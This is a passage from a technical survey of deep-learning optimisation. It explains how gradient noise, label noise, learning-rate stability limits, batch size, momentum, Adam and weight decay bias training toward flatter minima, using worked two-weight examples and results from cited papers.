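Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. For the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, the Hessian H is the sum of two parts. The first is the average product of each example's gradient with itself, and the second vanishes when the network's probabilities match those in the data. Late in training, the average gradient is much smaller than the gradients of single examples, so the first part is close to their covariance C. The noise therefore tends to be stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply, and Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed that C equals H near the end of training.

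This changes the calculation. If the noise in a direction of curvature h is proportional to h, the extra noise exactly offsets the steeper walls, and the weights spread by the same amount, with variance η/(2B), in every stiff direction. Putting this variance into the valley model gives a mean force of −(η/4B) · g′(y), so the effective potential is now (η/4B) · g(y). With many directions it becomes

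(η/4B) · Tr H,

where Tr H, the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures. This is also the average loss that Jastrzębski and colleagues calculated for weights jittering around a perfect solution. A 10 per cent increase in a steep direction now counts for more than the same percentage in a gentle one, whereas with uniform noise the two count equally. There is also no noise along the valley floor, where the curvature is zero, so the weights slide steadily towards flatter places instead of wandering.

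The match between C and H is only approximate. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) found numerically that the relation built on this match may not hold outside its special case, and that the noise covariance and the Hessian are separate factors. With squared loss, the match also fails at a solution that fits every example exactly, because the slope for each example is zero there, so the mini-batch noise vanishes but the curvature does not. The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has only one training example, so it has no mini-batch noise, and plain SGD stays at (4, ¼) if it reaches that point.

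### What label noise proves

Label noise avoids this problem. At every step, the algorithm adds a fresh random error to the correct answers before computing the slope, so no weight setting ever fits them exactly. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that with squared loss, a solution with zero training error attracts nearby weights exactly when it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of

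(1/m) · Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ, θ)‖²,

where f is the network's output. At zero error this equals the trace of the Hessian, apart from a constant factor.

The two-weight network shows how this works. Suppose that the target is 1 + ε, where ε is +σ or −σ at random, and let r = ab − 1 − ε be the error at one step. The updates are a ← a − ηrb and b ← b − ηra. Squaring them and subtracting gives

a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

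Without label noise, r falls to zero and the imbalance a² − b² stops changing. Label noise keeps the average of r² at or above σ², so the imbalance keeps shrinking while ab stays near 1. Weights that start at (4, ¼) move slowly along the curve of solutions towards (1, 1), and sharpness falls from about 16 to about 2. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance takes a little under 28,000 steps to halve, and about four times as long at half the learning rate.

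Blanc and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on 12 points from a curve. Without label noise, every run fitted the points, but the curve between them depended on the starting weights. When noise was added to the labels, ten different starts all led to simple curves made of straight pieces. The effect does not occur when only one layer is trainable, because the gradient of the output then does not depend on the weights.

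Their theorem covers only a short distance around a solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to longer runs. They showed that label-noise SGD, started near zero loss, comes close to a stationary point (one with no slope) of

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B.

For small learning rates, R is close to ¼ Tr H, so the penalty has the same form as the potential for aligned noise. The penalty grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, as the noise account requires. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and at the common setting of 0.9 it makes the penalty ten times stronger. The theorem guarantees only a solution where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, which may not be the flattest one.

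At higher learning rates, R penalises the steepest directions more heavily than the trace does. A direction of curvature h contributes −(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2) to R. When h is half the stability limit of 2/η, this is 39 per cent more than h/4. At 95 per cent of the limit it is about three times h/4, and at the limit it becomes infinite. The noise and stability accounts therefore overlap: the noise penalty is largest in directions where the steps are close to becoming unstable.

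Damian and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18, starting from two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but did poorly on test images. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76 per cent test accuracy, and the other came from a network first made to memorise random labels and had 48 per cent. They then trained both further while randomly changing labels with probability 0.2, which moved both networks to flatter regions. The first reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, and the second came within 1 per cent of it.

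Li, Wang and Arora proved how SGD behaves as the learning rate η approaches zero, allowing gradient noise of any shape. Movement across the valley settles in about 1/η steps, while movement along it takes about 1/η² steps to cover a substantial distance. They wanted to explain how SGD could improve "while staying within a single basin", since jumps between basins would take far too long at low learning rates. Their result therefore describes changes in width along one connected set of solutions and doesn't cover moves to a different set.

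The slow drift also brings the noise account closer to the argument about the number of updates. The drift per step is proportional to η²/B, and the number of steps in one pass through the data is proportional to 1/B, so halving the batch size at a fixed learning rate quadruples the drift per pass. Keskar and colleagues stopped each run when the loss ceased to improve. Drift along the low-loss set only begins to matter at that point, and the large-batch runs had moved much less far along the set. More updates would then help by giving the noise longer to act. Li, Wang and Arora cite experiments in which low learning rates did as well as high ones when given more training time.

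It is less clear how much of this applies to training with ordinary labels. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is the same as running plain SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, with slightly different labels, and they suggest that hard-to-fit data might have a similar effect. But Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which the weights cycle forever under mini-batch SGD. No fixed penalty can describe this, because weights that always moved to reduce a penalty could never return to an earlier position.

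Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied networks that only multiply their input by a series of matrices, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. Gradient descent from small starting weights learns the components of the target one after another, from largest to smallest. Mini-batch noise slowed this down but did not change the order. Without label noise, the final states had the same distribution as in training with no noise. With label noise, they roughly followed a Boltzmann distribution, like that of a physical system at a fixed temperature. The proofs need simplifying assumptions about the weights, but experiments without those assumptions gave similar results.

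### Confinement between connected solutions

If low-loss paths connect most trained networks, we need to explain why SGD does not wander along them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab propose that gradient noise prevents this. They trained several copies of a Wide ResNet-16-4 (a residual network with extra channels) on CIFAR-10 and connected pairs of them using Draxler's chain of intermediate networks. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature, measured by either the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, rose sharply towards the middle. On one path they estimated more of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and all of these rose.

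They argue that lower loss alone does not explain the higher curvature, because the loss fell only near the start of the path and then stayed level while the curvature kept rising.

To measure the force, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified form of SGD. The algorithm took 15 ordinary steps, moved the weights to the nearest point on the path, and repeated this. Returning to the path after every step would have removed the sideways jitter that produces the force. The networks moved back to the nearest end of the path, even where the loss rose on the way. They moved faster with smaller batches and with higher learning rates, even after the researchers allowed for the longer steps that higher rates produce. Adam and a form of momentum strengthened the effect.

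The return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. When the loss is level, the valley model predicts growth only in proportion to batch size. Here the rising loss pushed against the return, and larger batches bring the noise closer to being too weak to overcome that push. This would make the return time grow faster than proportionally, so the result does not count against the model.

These measurements depend on the chosen paths. The search selects paths for low loss and ignores curvature, so it may miss flatter routes between the same networks, and Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods favour certain paths. The interior networks also received only 25 passes of refinement, while the ends received 200 passes of ordinary training, so part of the difference in curvature may arise because the ends had longer to reach flat regions. Without the projection, SGD left the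 path, so the experiment does not show that an unconstrained network would return to the end it came from.

Di Carlo and colleagues also applied the splitting method of Frankle and colleagues, in which two copies of a partly trained network finish training on differently ordered data. As they moved the split later in training, the loss barrier on the straight line between the two finished ResNet-20s shrank quickly, but a bump in sharpness remained. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. They conclude that loss barriers matter more early in training and entropic barriers matter more later.

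This comparison uses the highest value along the line divided by the lowest, for both loss and sharpness. These ratios show that the bump in curvature lasts longer than the barrier in loss, but they don't show which keeps the networks apart more strongly. In the valley model, that depends on how the rise in loss compares with the rise in (T/2) · Σ ln hᵢ. Calculating the second rise would require estimates of the temperature T and of many curvatures hᵢ, not only the largest.

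## The view that the learning rate excludes sharp regions

In the gradient-noise account, random pushes add up over many steps and make sharp solutions unlikely. The stability account is that a high enough learning rate rules them out altogether, because the steps overshoot by ever larger amounts. This happens even when every step uses the whole dataset and so involves no randomness.

### The 2/η limit

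Take a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires h to be below 2/η.

| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Factor at curvature 8 | Factor at curvature 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
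| 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.6 | −0.25 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight near the minimum of curvature 8 converges to it. Near the minimum of curvature 25, a weight that starts 0.01 away overshoots to the other side at every step. Its distance from the minimum grows by half each time and exceeds 1 after 12 steps. At half the learning rate, both minima are stable.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, has to be below 2/η. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness at a solution is a² + b², and a learning rate of 0.2 sets the limit at 10. This excludes (4, ¼), with sharpness of about 16, and keeps (1, 1), with sharpness 2. The solutions with positive weights form a connected curve, and only the part with a between about 0.32 and 3.15 remains. The limit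 can therefore change the width of the solution that training reaches without changing the connected family it belongs to. It would exclude a whole family only if every solution in it were too sharp.

### Sharpness rises to meet the limit

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) trained two small networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that training finished at solutions with sharpness close to 2/η. They trained each network on 1,000 images with a squared loss until the loss fell below 0.0001. The limit does not explain why the sharpness should end up close to 2/η, because it allows every flatter solution too.

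| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, Fashion MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Training at lower learning rates did not reach the flatter solutions that training at higher rates reached. Wu and colleagues guessed that this was because sharp solutions are more numerous.

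Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found a better explanation by tracking the sharpness during training. While the sharpness is below 2/η, full-batch gradient descent tends to raise it, which they call progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With ordinary steps, the sharpness rises to 2/η and then hovers at or just above that value. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

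Keeping that VGG's sharpness below the limit throughout training is impractical, because it would take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5.

The clearest evidence that the learning rate constrains sharpness comes from changing the rate partway through a run. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit on sharpness is 200, until the sharpness had levelled off. After 6,000 steps they cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and levelled off only near the new limit of 300.

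For many of the networks tested, runs with different learning rates also followed the same path until each run's sharpness reached the limit set by its learning rate. Up to that point, the learning rate changed only how fast a run moved along the path. Runs of the transformer tested on a small language-modelling task did not share a path, though their sharpness also rose to the limit.

The pattern held for eleven architectures on a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, and for networks with normalisation layers. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the usual classification loss, sharpness tends to fall at the end of training, as the predicted probabilities move closer to 0 or 1. A final measurement can therefore be well below 2/η even if that limit constrained the sharpness for most of training.

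### Why training does not diverge

On a quadratic loss, crossing the limit means divergence. In a neural network, the curvature itself changes as the weights move up the valley walls. The two-weight network shows the effect. If it starts at (4, 0.26) with a learning rate of 0.2, the error ab − 1 takes these values in turn:

0.04, −0.09, 0.20, −0.43, 0.95, −2.07, 4.11, −5.77, −0.14.

The error first grows as the quadratic calculation predicts, then collapses. As in the label-noise example, each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error. Random labels kept r away from zero in that example, whereas overshooting does so here, and the large swings quickly reduce the imbalance. The weights settle near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is about 2.4. Training involves no noise, because there is only one training example and its target is fixed.

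This solution lies on the same curve as (4, ¼), but the straight line between them has a loss barrier of about 0.42. A jump caused by instability can therefore break linear connectivity without taking the network to a separate family of solutions.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that a similar feedback operates in general. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Expanding the loss to third order, one order beyond the quadratic, gives approximately

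x ← −(1 + ηy)x,

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

α measures how strongly moving downhill on the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it passes the limit, y is positive and x grows in magnitude, changing sign at each step. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. It eventually drops below the limit, after which x shrinks and the cycle begins again.

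The same force lowers the sharpness here as in the noise account's model, where it pulls the weights towards the flatter part of the valley. The accounts differ over what keeps the weights off the valley floor, which is random batches in the noise account and overshooting in this one.

Damian and colleagues concluded that gradient descent approximately minimises the loss subject to sharpness staying at or below 2/η. Their analysis covers one unstable direction and assumes that progressive sharpening continues. Networks often have several unstable directions at once, and the oscillations along them then interact in ways that are hard to follow step by step.

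Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by averaging over the oscillations. With one unstable direction, the averaged weights follow the equation

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S], with σ² = 2α/β,

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations. This is the only value of σ² at which the downward push on sharpness exactly cancels progressive sharpening. With several unstable directions, a matrix of variances takes its place. The derivation is informal, but the equation predicted both the path of the weights and the size of the oscillations closely in several architectures. It was less accurate at very high learning rates and, on some tasks, with the usual classification loss.

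In the central flow, the learning rate has two separate effects. It sets how fast training moves, and through the sharpness limit 2/η it determines which part of the landscape training can occupy for long. A higher rate confines training to a smaller part but moves it through that part faster. The theory assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain why neural networks tend to show it.

The two-weight network ended at a sharpness of 2.4, far below its limit of 10, whereas full-batch training of real networks usually stays near the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such a gap is common in simple models. They constructed a simple function for which they proved that gradient descent ends just below 2/η.

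### Starting above the limit

A learning rate can also be too high for the curvature at the starting weights. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case for a network with one hidden layer of n linear units, one training example and a target of zero. The paper measures curvature by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. This matrix records how much changing the weights to alter the output for one example also alters the output for another. With squared loss and a perfect fit, λ equals the sharpness.

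If the network's output is f, a step of gradient descent changes λ exactly as follows:

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

Three outcomes are possible, depending on the starting curvature λ₀. If η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to its target and, in a wide network, λ hardly changes. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows until f²/n is large enough to lower λ. Once λ falls below 2/η, training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η is above 4/λ₀, the output and the curvature grow together and training diverges. The two-weight run above began with ηλ at about 3.2, which is in the catapult range.

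They tested these predictions on deeper networks trained with SGD and squared loss. In a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the learning rate 2/λ₀ was about 0.18. Below that rate, λ did not depend on the learning rate early in training. Above it, λ fell below 2/η, and the initial surge in loss lasted fewer than ten steps. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the theoretical maximum. The linear model therefore does not capture everything that lowers the curvature in these networks.

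A catapult in the first few steps is also one way the starting learning rate can affect the result after training switches to a lower rate. The final region is not necessarily flatter, because progressive sharpening can resume once the rate falls.

### Batch size and disagreement between examples

Mini-batches add a second stability condition. Suppose that all n training examples share a minimum at x = 0, but that the loss of example i has its own curvature aᵢ there. Let a be the mean of these curvatures and s their standard deviation, which Wu and colleagues call non-uniformity. A step on a random batch multiplies x by one minus η times the batch's average curvature, so the factor varies from step to step. Each step multiplies the average of x² by

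(1 − ηa)² + η²s² · (n − B)/(B(n − 1)).

The minimum is stable if this is at most 1. When the batch is small compared with the dataset, the second term is close to η²s²/B. With η = 0.1, a = 8 and s = 20, the first term is 0.04, so full-batch gradient descent converges easily. A batch of eight brings the total to 0.54, which is still stable, but a batch of four brings it to 1.04 and makes the minimum unstable. The full expression matters for small datasets. With 50 examples, a batch of four gives 0.98, so the minimum is stable.

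For many weights, the theorem replaces a with the Hessian H and s² with Σ, the average of the squared single-example Hessians minus H². The minimum is stable if the largest eigenvalue of

(I − ηH)² + η²(n − B)/(B(n − 1)) · Σ

is at most 1. In one dimension this condition is both necessary and sufficient, but in higher dimensions Wu and colleagues proved only that it is sufficient. It implies two simpler limits: sharpness of at most 2/η and, for small batches, non-uniformity of at most about √B/η.

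The condition concerns an average over all possible runs, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Suppose four in every 29 examples have curvature 58 and the others have none, which gives a = 8 and s = 20. In a large dataset with batches of four, the average of x² grows by 4 per cent per step. In a typical run, however, x shrinks by about 20 per cent per step, because large overshoots are rare. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the sign of this typical growth rate as the proper extension of the 2/η condition to SGD. The stricter test on the average is still informative, because a real valley is quadratic only near its floor, so one rare overshoot may throw the weights out of it.

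Wu and colleagues tested their condition by restarting training from existing solutions. They first used full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 to fit a set of Fashion MNIST images, 200 of which had random labels, and reached a solution with a sharpness of 19.9 and a non-uniformity of 51.7. At that learning rate, the limit on non-uniformity is 20 for batches of four and 100 for batches of 100. As predicted, SGD left the solution when it used batches of four and stayed when it used batches of 100. Full-batch gradient descent also left the solution when they raised the learning rate to 0.3 or 0.5, which lowered the sharpness limit to 6.7 or 4.

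The weights left the old solution within a few steps and quickly reached a flatter area. Random motion should take exponentially long to carry the weights over a barrier, so the fast escape is good evidence that instability caused it. The experiment shows that the width changed, but Wu and colleagues did not look for low-loss paths between the old and new solutions, so it is unknown whether the two belong to the same connected family.

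Their theory predicts the effect of batch size less precisely than that of the learning rate. In the small CIFAR-10 network at a learning rate of 0.01, non-uniformity was about 350 with full batches and 100 with batches of four. The predicted maximum for batches of four was 200. Smaller batches also produced lower sharpness, although a limit on non-uniformity does not by itself require this. Sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in every network they examined, so a limit on one also restrained the other.

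These limits do not depend on η/B alone. Multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by four leaves the noise scale unchanged, but halves the limit on non-uniformity and divides the limit on sharpness by four.

Later proofs tie the batch condition more directly to the Hessian. For squared loss, Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise and how it helps select flat minima*, proved that at a stable solution the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures is at most of order √B/η. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) limits the trace, the sum of all the curvatures, to 2/η, whatever the size of the network or dataset. This is far stricter than the full-batch rule. With 100 equally curved directions and a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent allows a curvature of 20 in each direction, while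 the trace limit allows 0.2.

*A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the learning rate sets how high the weights stay above the floor of a valley in the loss, and that the batch size sets how widely they explore. Xing and colleagues measured the loss at ten points along each training step of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. With full batches, successive gradients soon pointed in nearly opposite directions, as they would if the weights were bouncing between two valley walls. With batches of 100, the reversals were less exact, and after 40 steps the weights had moved about 1.7 from the start, compared with 1.4 for full batches. The valley floor had bumps, but the weights passed above them. No step in the first or tenth epoch crossed a point with higher loss than both its ends, and only 13 of about 450 steps did so in the hundredth. These results count against the idea that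 SGD repeatedly climbs over barriers during training.

It is less clear what replaces the edge of stability under SGD. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the full-batch sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches both lower it. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that the curvature of the full loss can be misleading, because each step follows the loss of its own batch. Oscillation is also an unreliable sign of instability, because noise alone can cause it. The proposed replacement is batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's slope.

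*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tests whether batch sharpness settles near 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is 200, batch sharpness was about 183 with batches of 100. Full-batch sharpness in the same runs was about 200, compared with 208 under full-batch gradient descent. The paper presents this as confirmation, but full-batch sharpness was closer to the limit, and mini-batches had lowered it by only 4 per cent. These results are weak evidence that batch sharpness is the controlling quantity.

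### Momentum and Adam

Momentum raises the limit on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that for a standard form of momentum with parameter β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9. In their full-batch experiments, the sharpness rose to this limit and levelled off there.

Adam rescales the slope for each weight, so it needs a different measure of curvature. If P is the diagonal matrix of the estimates it divides by, the relevant quantity is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, called the preconditioned sharpness. Its limit is

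(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. The figure is ten times that for standard momentum because Adam averages past slopes instead of adding them up.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) first confirmed this limit with P held fixed. Full-batch training with Adam itself, where P keeps changing, also brought the preconditioned sharpness to about 38/η. Seven other adaptive methods did the same on a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10.

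*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its limit, because larger entries in P compensate for steeper curvature. Wu and colleagues described the extreme case in 2018. If P equalled H, then P⁻¹H would be the identity matrix, and every minimum would be stable at any learning rate up to 2. However, the central-flow analysis indicates that adaptive methods also steer towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps.

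The 2019 tunnel measurements used Adam, so a higher learning rate would have lowered the upper limit on preconditioned sharpness, but this does not directly imply a wider tunnel.

### The finite-step correction

Step length also affects training below the limit, though more gently. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with smooth downhill movement in infinitely small steps. To a close approximation, finite steps follow the smooth path of a slightly different loss,

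L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The one-weight quadratic shows why the correction has a factor of a quarter. Adding the correction turns ½hx² into ½(h + ½ηh²)x². Smooth descent on this corrected loss for a time η multiplies x by exp(−ηh − ½η²h²), which matches the real step's factor of 1 − ηh up to terms of order η³. With η = 0.1 and h = 2, a real step multiplies x by 0.8, while smooth descent multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the corrected one.

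The correction penalises steep slopes, and Barrett and Dherin found that it biases training towards flat minima. However, it vanishes at every minimum because the slope there is zero. With full batches, it can influence which solution training approaches but cannot move the weights from one perfect solution to another.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the calculation to mini-batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) to Adam and a related method, RMSProp. In the per-batch form given by *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the penalty is η/4 times the squared slope of the batch's own loss. Averaging it over random batches that are small compared with the dataset gives

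L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) · Tr C,

where C is the covariance of the single-example gradients. The last term depends on the noise scale η/B and need not vanish at a minimum. Where C matches the Hessian, it becomes (η/4B) · Tr H, the same penalty that the noise account gives for noise aligned with the curvature. At low learning rates, the two accounts therefore partly describe one effect.

They differ again at the edge of stability, because the correction assumes small steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of h = 25, it predicts that a single step removes more than 99 per cent of the error, but the step actually makes the error 50 per cent larger. In their central-flow experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that the corrected flow was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected one below the limit but failed at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent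 and smooth descent arises. They raise the same objection to the stochastic differential equations of the noise account. With full batches the noise term disappears, leaving smooth descent, which has no limit at 2/η.

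## The view that weight decay and dropout restrict the reachable solutions

In the noise and stability accounts, the loss landscape stays fixed and the settings change how the weights move across it. Regularisation can also change the landscape. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. Adding a small L2 penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) leaves only two minima, close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because these are the original minima closest to the origin. In this network, a² + b² is also the sharpness of a solution, so the penalty selects the flattest solutions without noise or overshooting.

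The selection takes time. Once ab has settled near 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηλ. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the imbalance takes about 6,900 steps to halve, or nearly 18 passes through CIFAR-10 at batch size 128. A run can therefore end at a solution that the penalty would have ruled out with more training.

According to the weight-constraint account, regularisation restricts the solutions that real networks can reach in much the same way. The main difficulty for this account is that many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the length of the weights before them. A penalty on that length therefore cannot exclude any function.

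### L2 penalties and decoupled weight decay

Adam divides the update to weight i by sᵢ, an estimate of the weight's usual slope, so an L2 penalty shrinks the weight by the fraction ηλ/sᵢ at each step. A weight with a usual slope of 0.001 therefore shrinks by a fraction a hundred times larger than one with a usual slope of 0.1. AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled weight decay, shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηλ.

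Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no L2 coefficient can reproduce decoupled decay when an optimiser scales each weight's gradient differently. If Adam's estimates sᵢ stayed fixed, AdamW would behave like Adam with the penalty (λ/2) · Σ sᵢθᵢ², which is strongest for weights with large gradients. Suppose s is four times as large for a as for b in the two-weight network. A small penalty of this kind then selects a solution near (0.71, 1.41), with a sharpness of 2.5, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty selects one on the same curve near (1, 1), with a sharpness of 2. In practice Adam updates its estimates at every step, so no fixed penalty describes AdamW exactly.

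On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling reduced Adam's test error by a relative 15 per cent or so and made tuning easier. With an L2 penalty, the best penalty depended on the learning rate, so changing one meant changing the other. They could tune the two separately because their weight decay shrank the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, whatever the learning rate. Later papers mostly use the fraction ηλ, which makes the shrinkage depend on the learning rate again.

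### Scale-invariant weights

Let w be the weights before a normalisation layer. They are scale-invariant, meaning that the loss depends only on their direction, so multiplying them by a positive number c gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and H(cw) = H(w)/c²,

where H is the Hessian. Doubling the weights halves the slope and reduces the curvature to a quarter.

Let r be the length of w, and let g be the size of the loss gradient at the point in the same direction with length 1. The gradient at w has size g/r, so an SGD step moves the weights by ηg/r and turns them by about ηg/r² radians. The ratio η/r² is called the effective learning rate. Scaling w does not change the loss, so each step is at right angles to w and makes it longer. Without weight decay, the weights therefore keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports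 that the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes with it.

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect in such networks and acts only through the effective learning rate. This is right in the sense that every direction of w remains available at every length. But the effective learning rate also determines which directions are stable. If the loss has curvature k with respect to the angle of w, its ordinary curvature is k/r², and the stability limit of 2/η becomes

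k ≤ 2r²/η.

At a learning rate of η = 0.1, weights of length 10 are stable up to an angular curvature of 2,000, but weights of length 5 are stable only up to 500. The limit on ordinary sharpness is 20 in both cases. Weight decay can therefore exclude solutions that are narrow in angle by keeping the weights short, but it does so by making those solutions unstable, which is the mechanism in the stability account.

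### The balance between growth and decay

Weight decay shortens the weights at each step and the gradient step lengthens them, so the squared length changes as follows:

r² ← (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²g²/r².

The two effects balance when r⁴ is about ηg²/(2λ). Substituting this into the angle per step, ηg/r², gives

√(2ηλ).

*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression. The slope g cancels, so the angle the weights turn per step depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees. Adam's steps do not shrink as the weights grow, so its effective learning rate is η/r, but a similar calculation gives the same angle at equilibrium.

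Without weight decay, and with g constant, the angle after t steps is about 1/√(2t). The learning rate doesn't affect this because a higher rate makes the steps longer but also makes the weights grow more. The angle falls to 0.01 after 5,000 steps and to 0.001 after 500,000.

The balance takes roughly 1/(4ηλ) steps to develop, which is 5,000 steps at these settings. If the learning rate then drops tenfold, the angle per step immediately falls from 0.01 to 0.001. As the weights slowly shorten, the angle rises again towards 0.0032, but this takes tens of thousands of steps, and many runs end before then. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) proposes lowering λ in proportion to the learning rate, and reports that this keeps the sizes of weights and slopes more stable. This is because the equilibrium length depends on η/λ, as the formula for r⁴ shows, and the proposed change keeps that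 ratio constant.

### Sharper solutions with wider angles

*Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) cites two findings about regularisation that appear to conflict. In the 2019 tunnel measurement, a stronger L2 penalty widened the tunnel. The other finding is that a weaker L2 penalty gives smaller Hessian eigenvalues, which normally means a flatter solution.

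The second finding, from *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020), is that sharpness rose with the penalty in a classifier with no hidden layers trained on MNIST. Sharpness was 12.3 without a penalty, 14.2 at λ = 0.0001 and 15.8 at λ = 0.0005. This classifier's loss is convex, so it has only one low-loss region. The penalty moved the solution and changed its sharpness, but it cannot have led training to a different region.

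Weight size can reconcile the two findings. In this invented example, the weights are scale-invariant, and the width is how far they must move in the steepest direction to raise the loss by 0.01.

| L2 penalty | Length of weights | Sharpness | Absolute width | Angular width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.41° |
| Strong | 5 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.57° |

The strongly regularised solution is eight times sharper than the weakly regularised one, but its angular width is 40 per cent larger. Making the weights four times shorter without changing their direction would have made the solution sixteen times sharper, so its curvature with respect to angle has halved. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for length by multiplying the largest eigenvalue by the squared length of the weights, which gives 400 for the weakly regularised solution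 and 200 for the strongly regularised one.

This may not account for all of Granziol's results. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, sharpness was almost 30 times lower without the penalty. For the unregularised solution to be narrower in angle, its weight vector would have to be at least 5.5 times as long as the regularised one. When Granziol measured curvature with the normalisation layers in the mode used for prediction, sharpness was nearly 1,000 times lower without the penalty, and the weight vector would have to be about 32 times as long.

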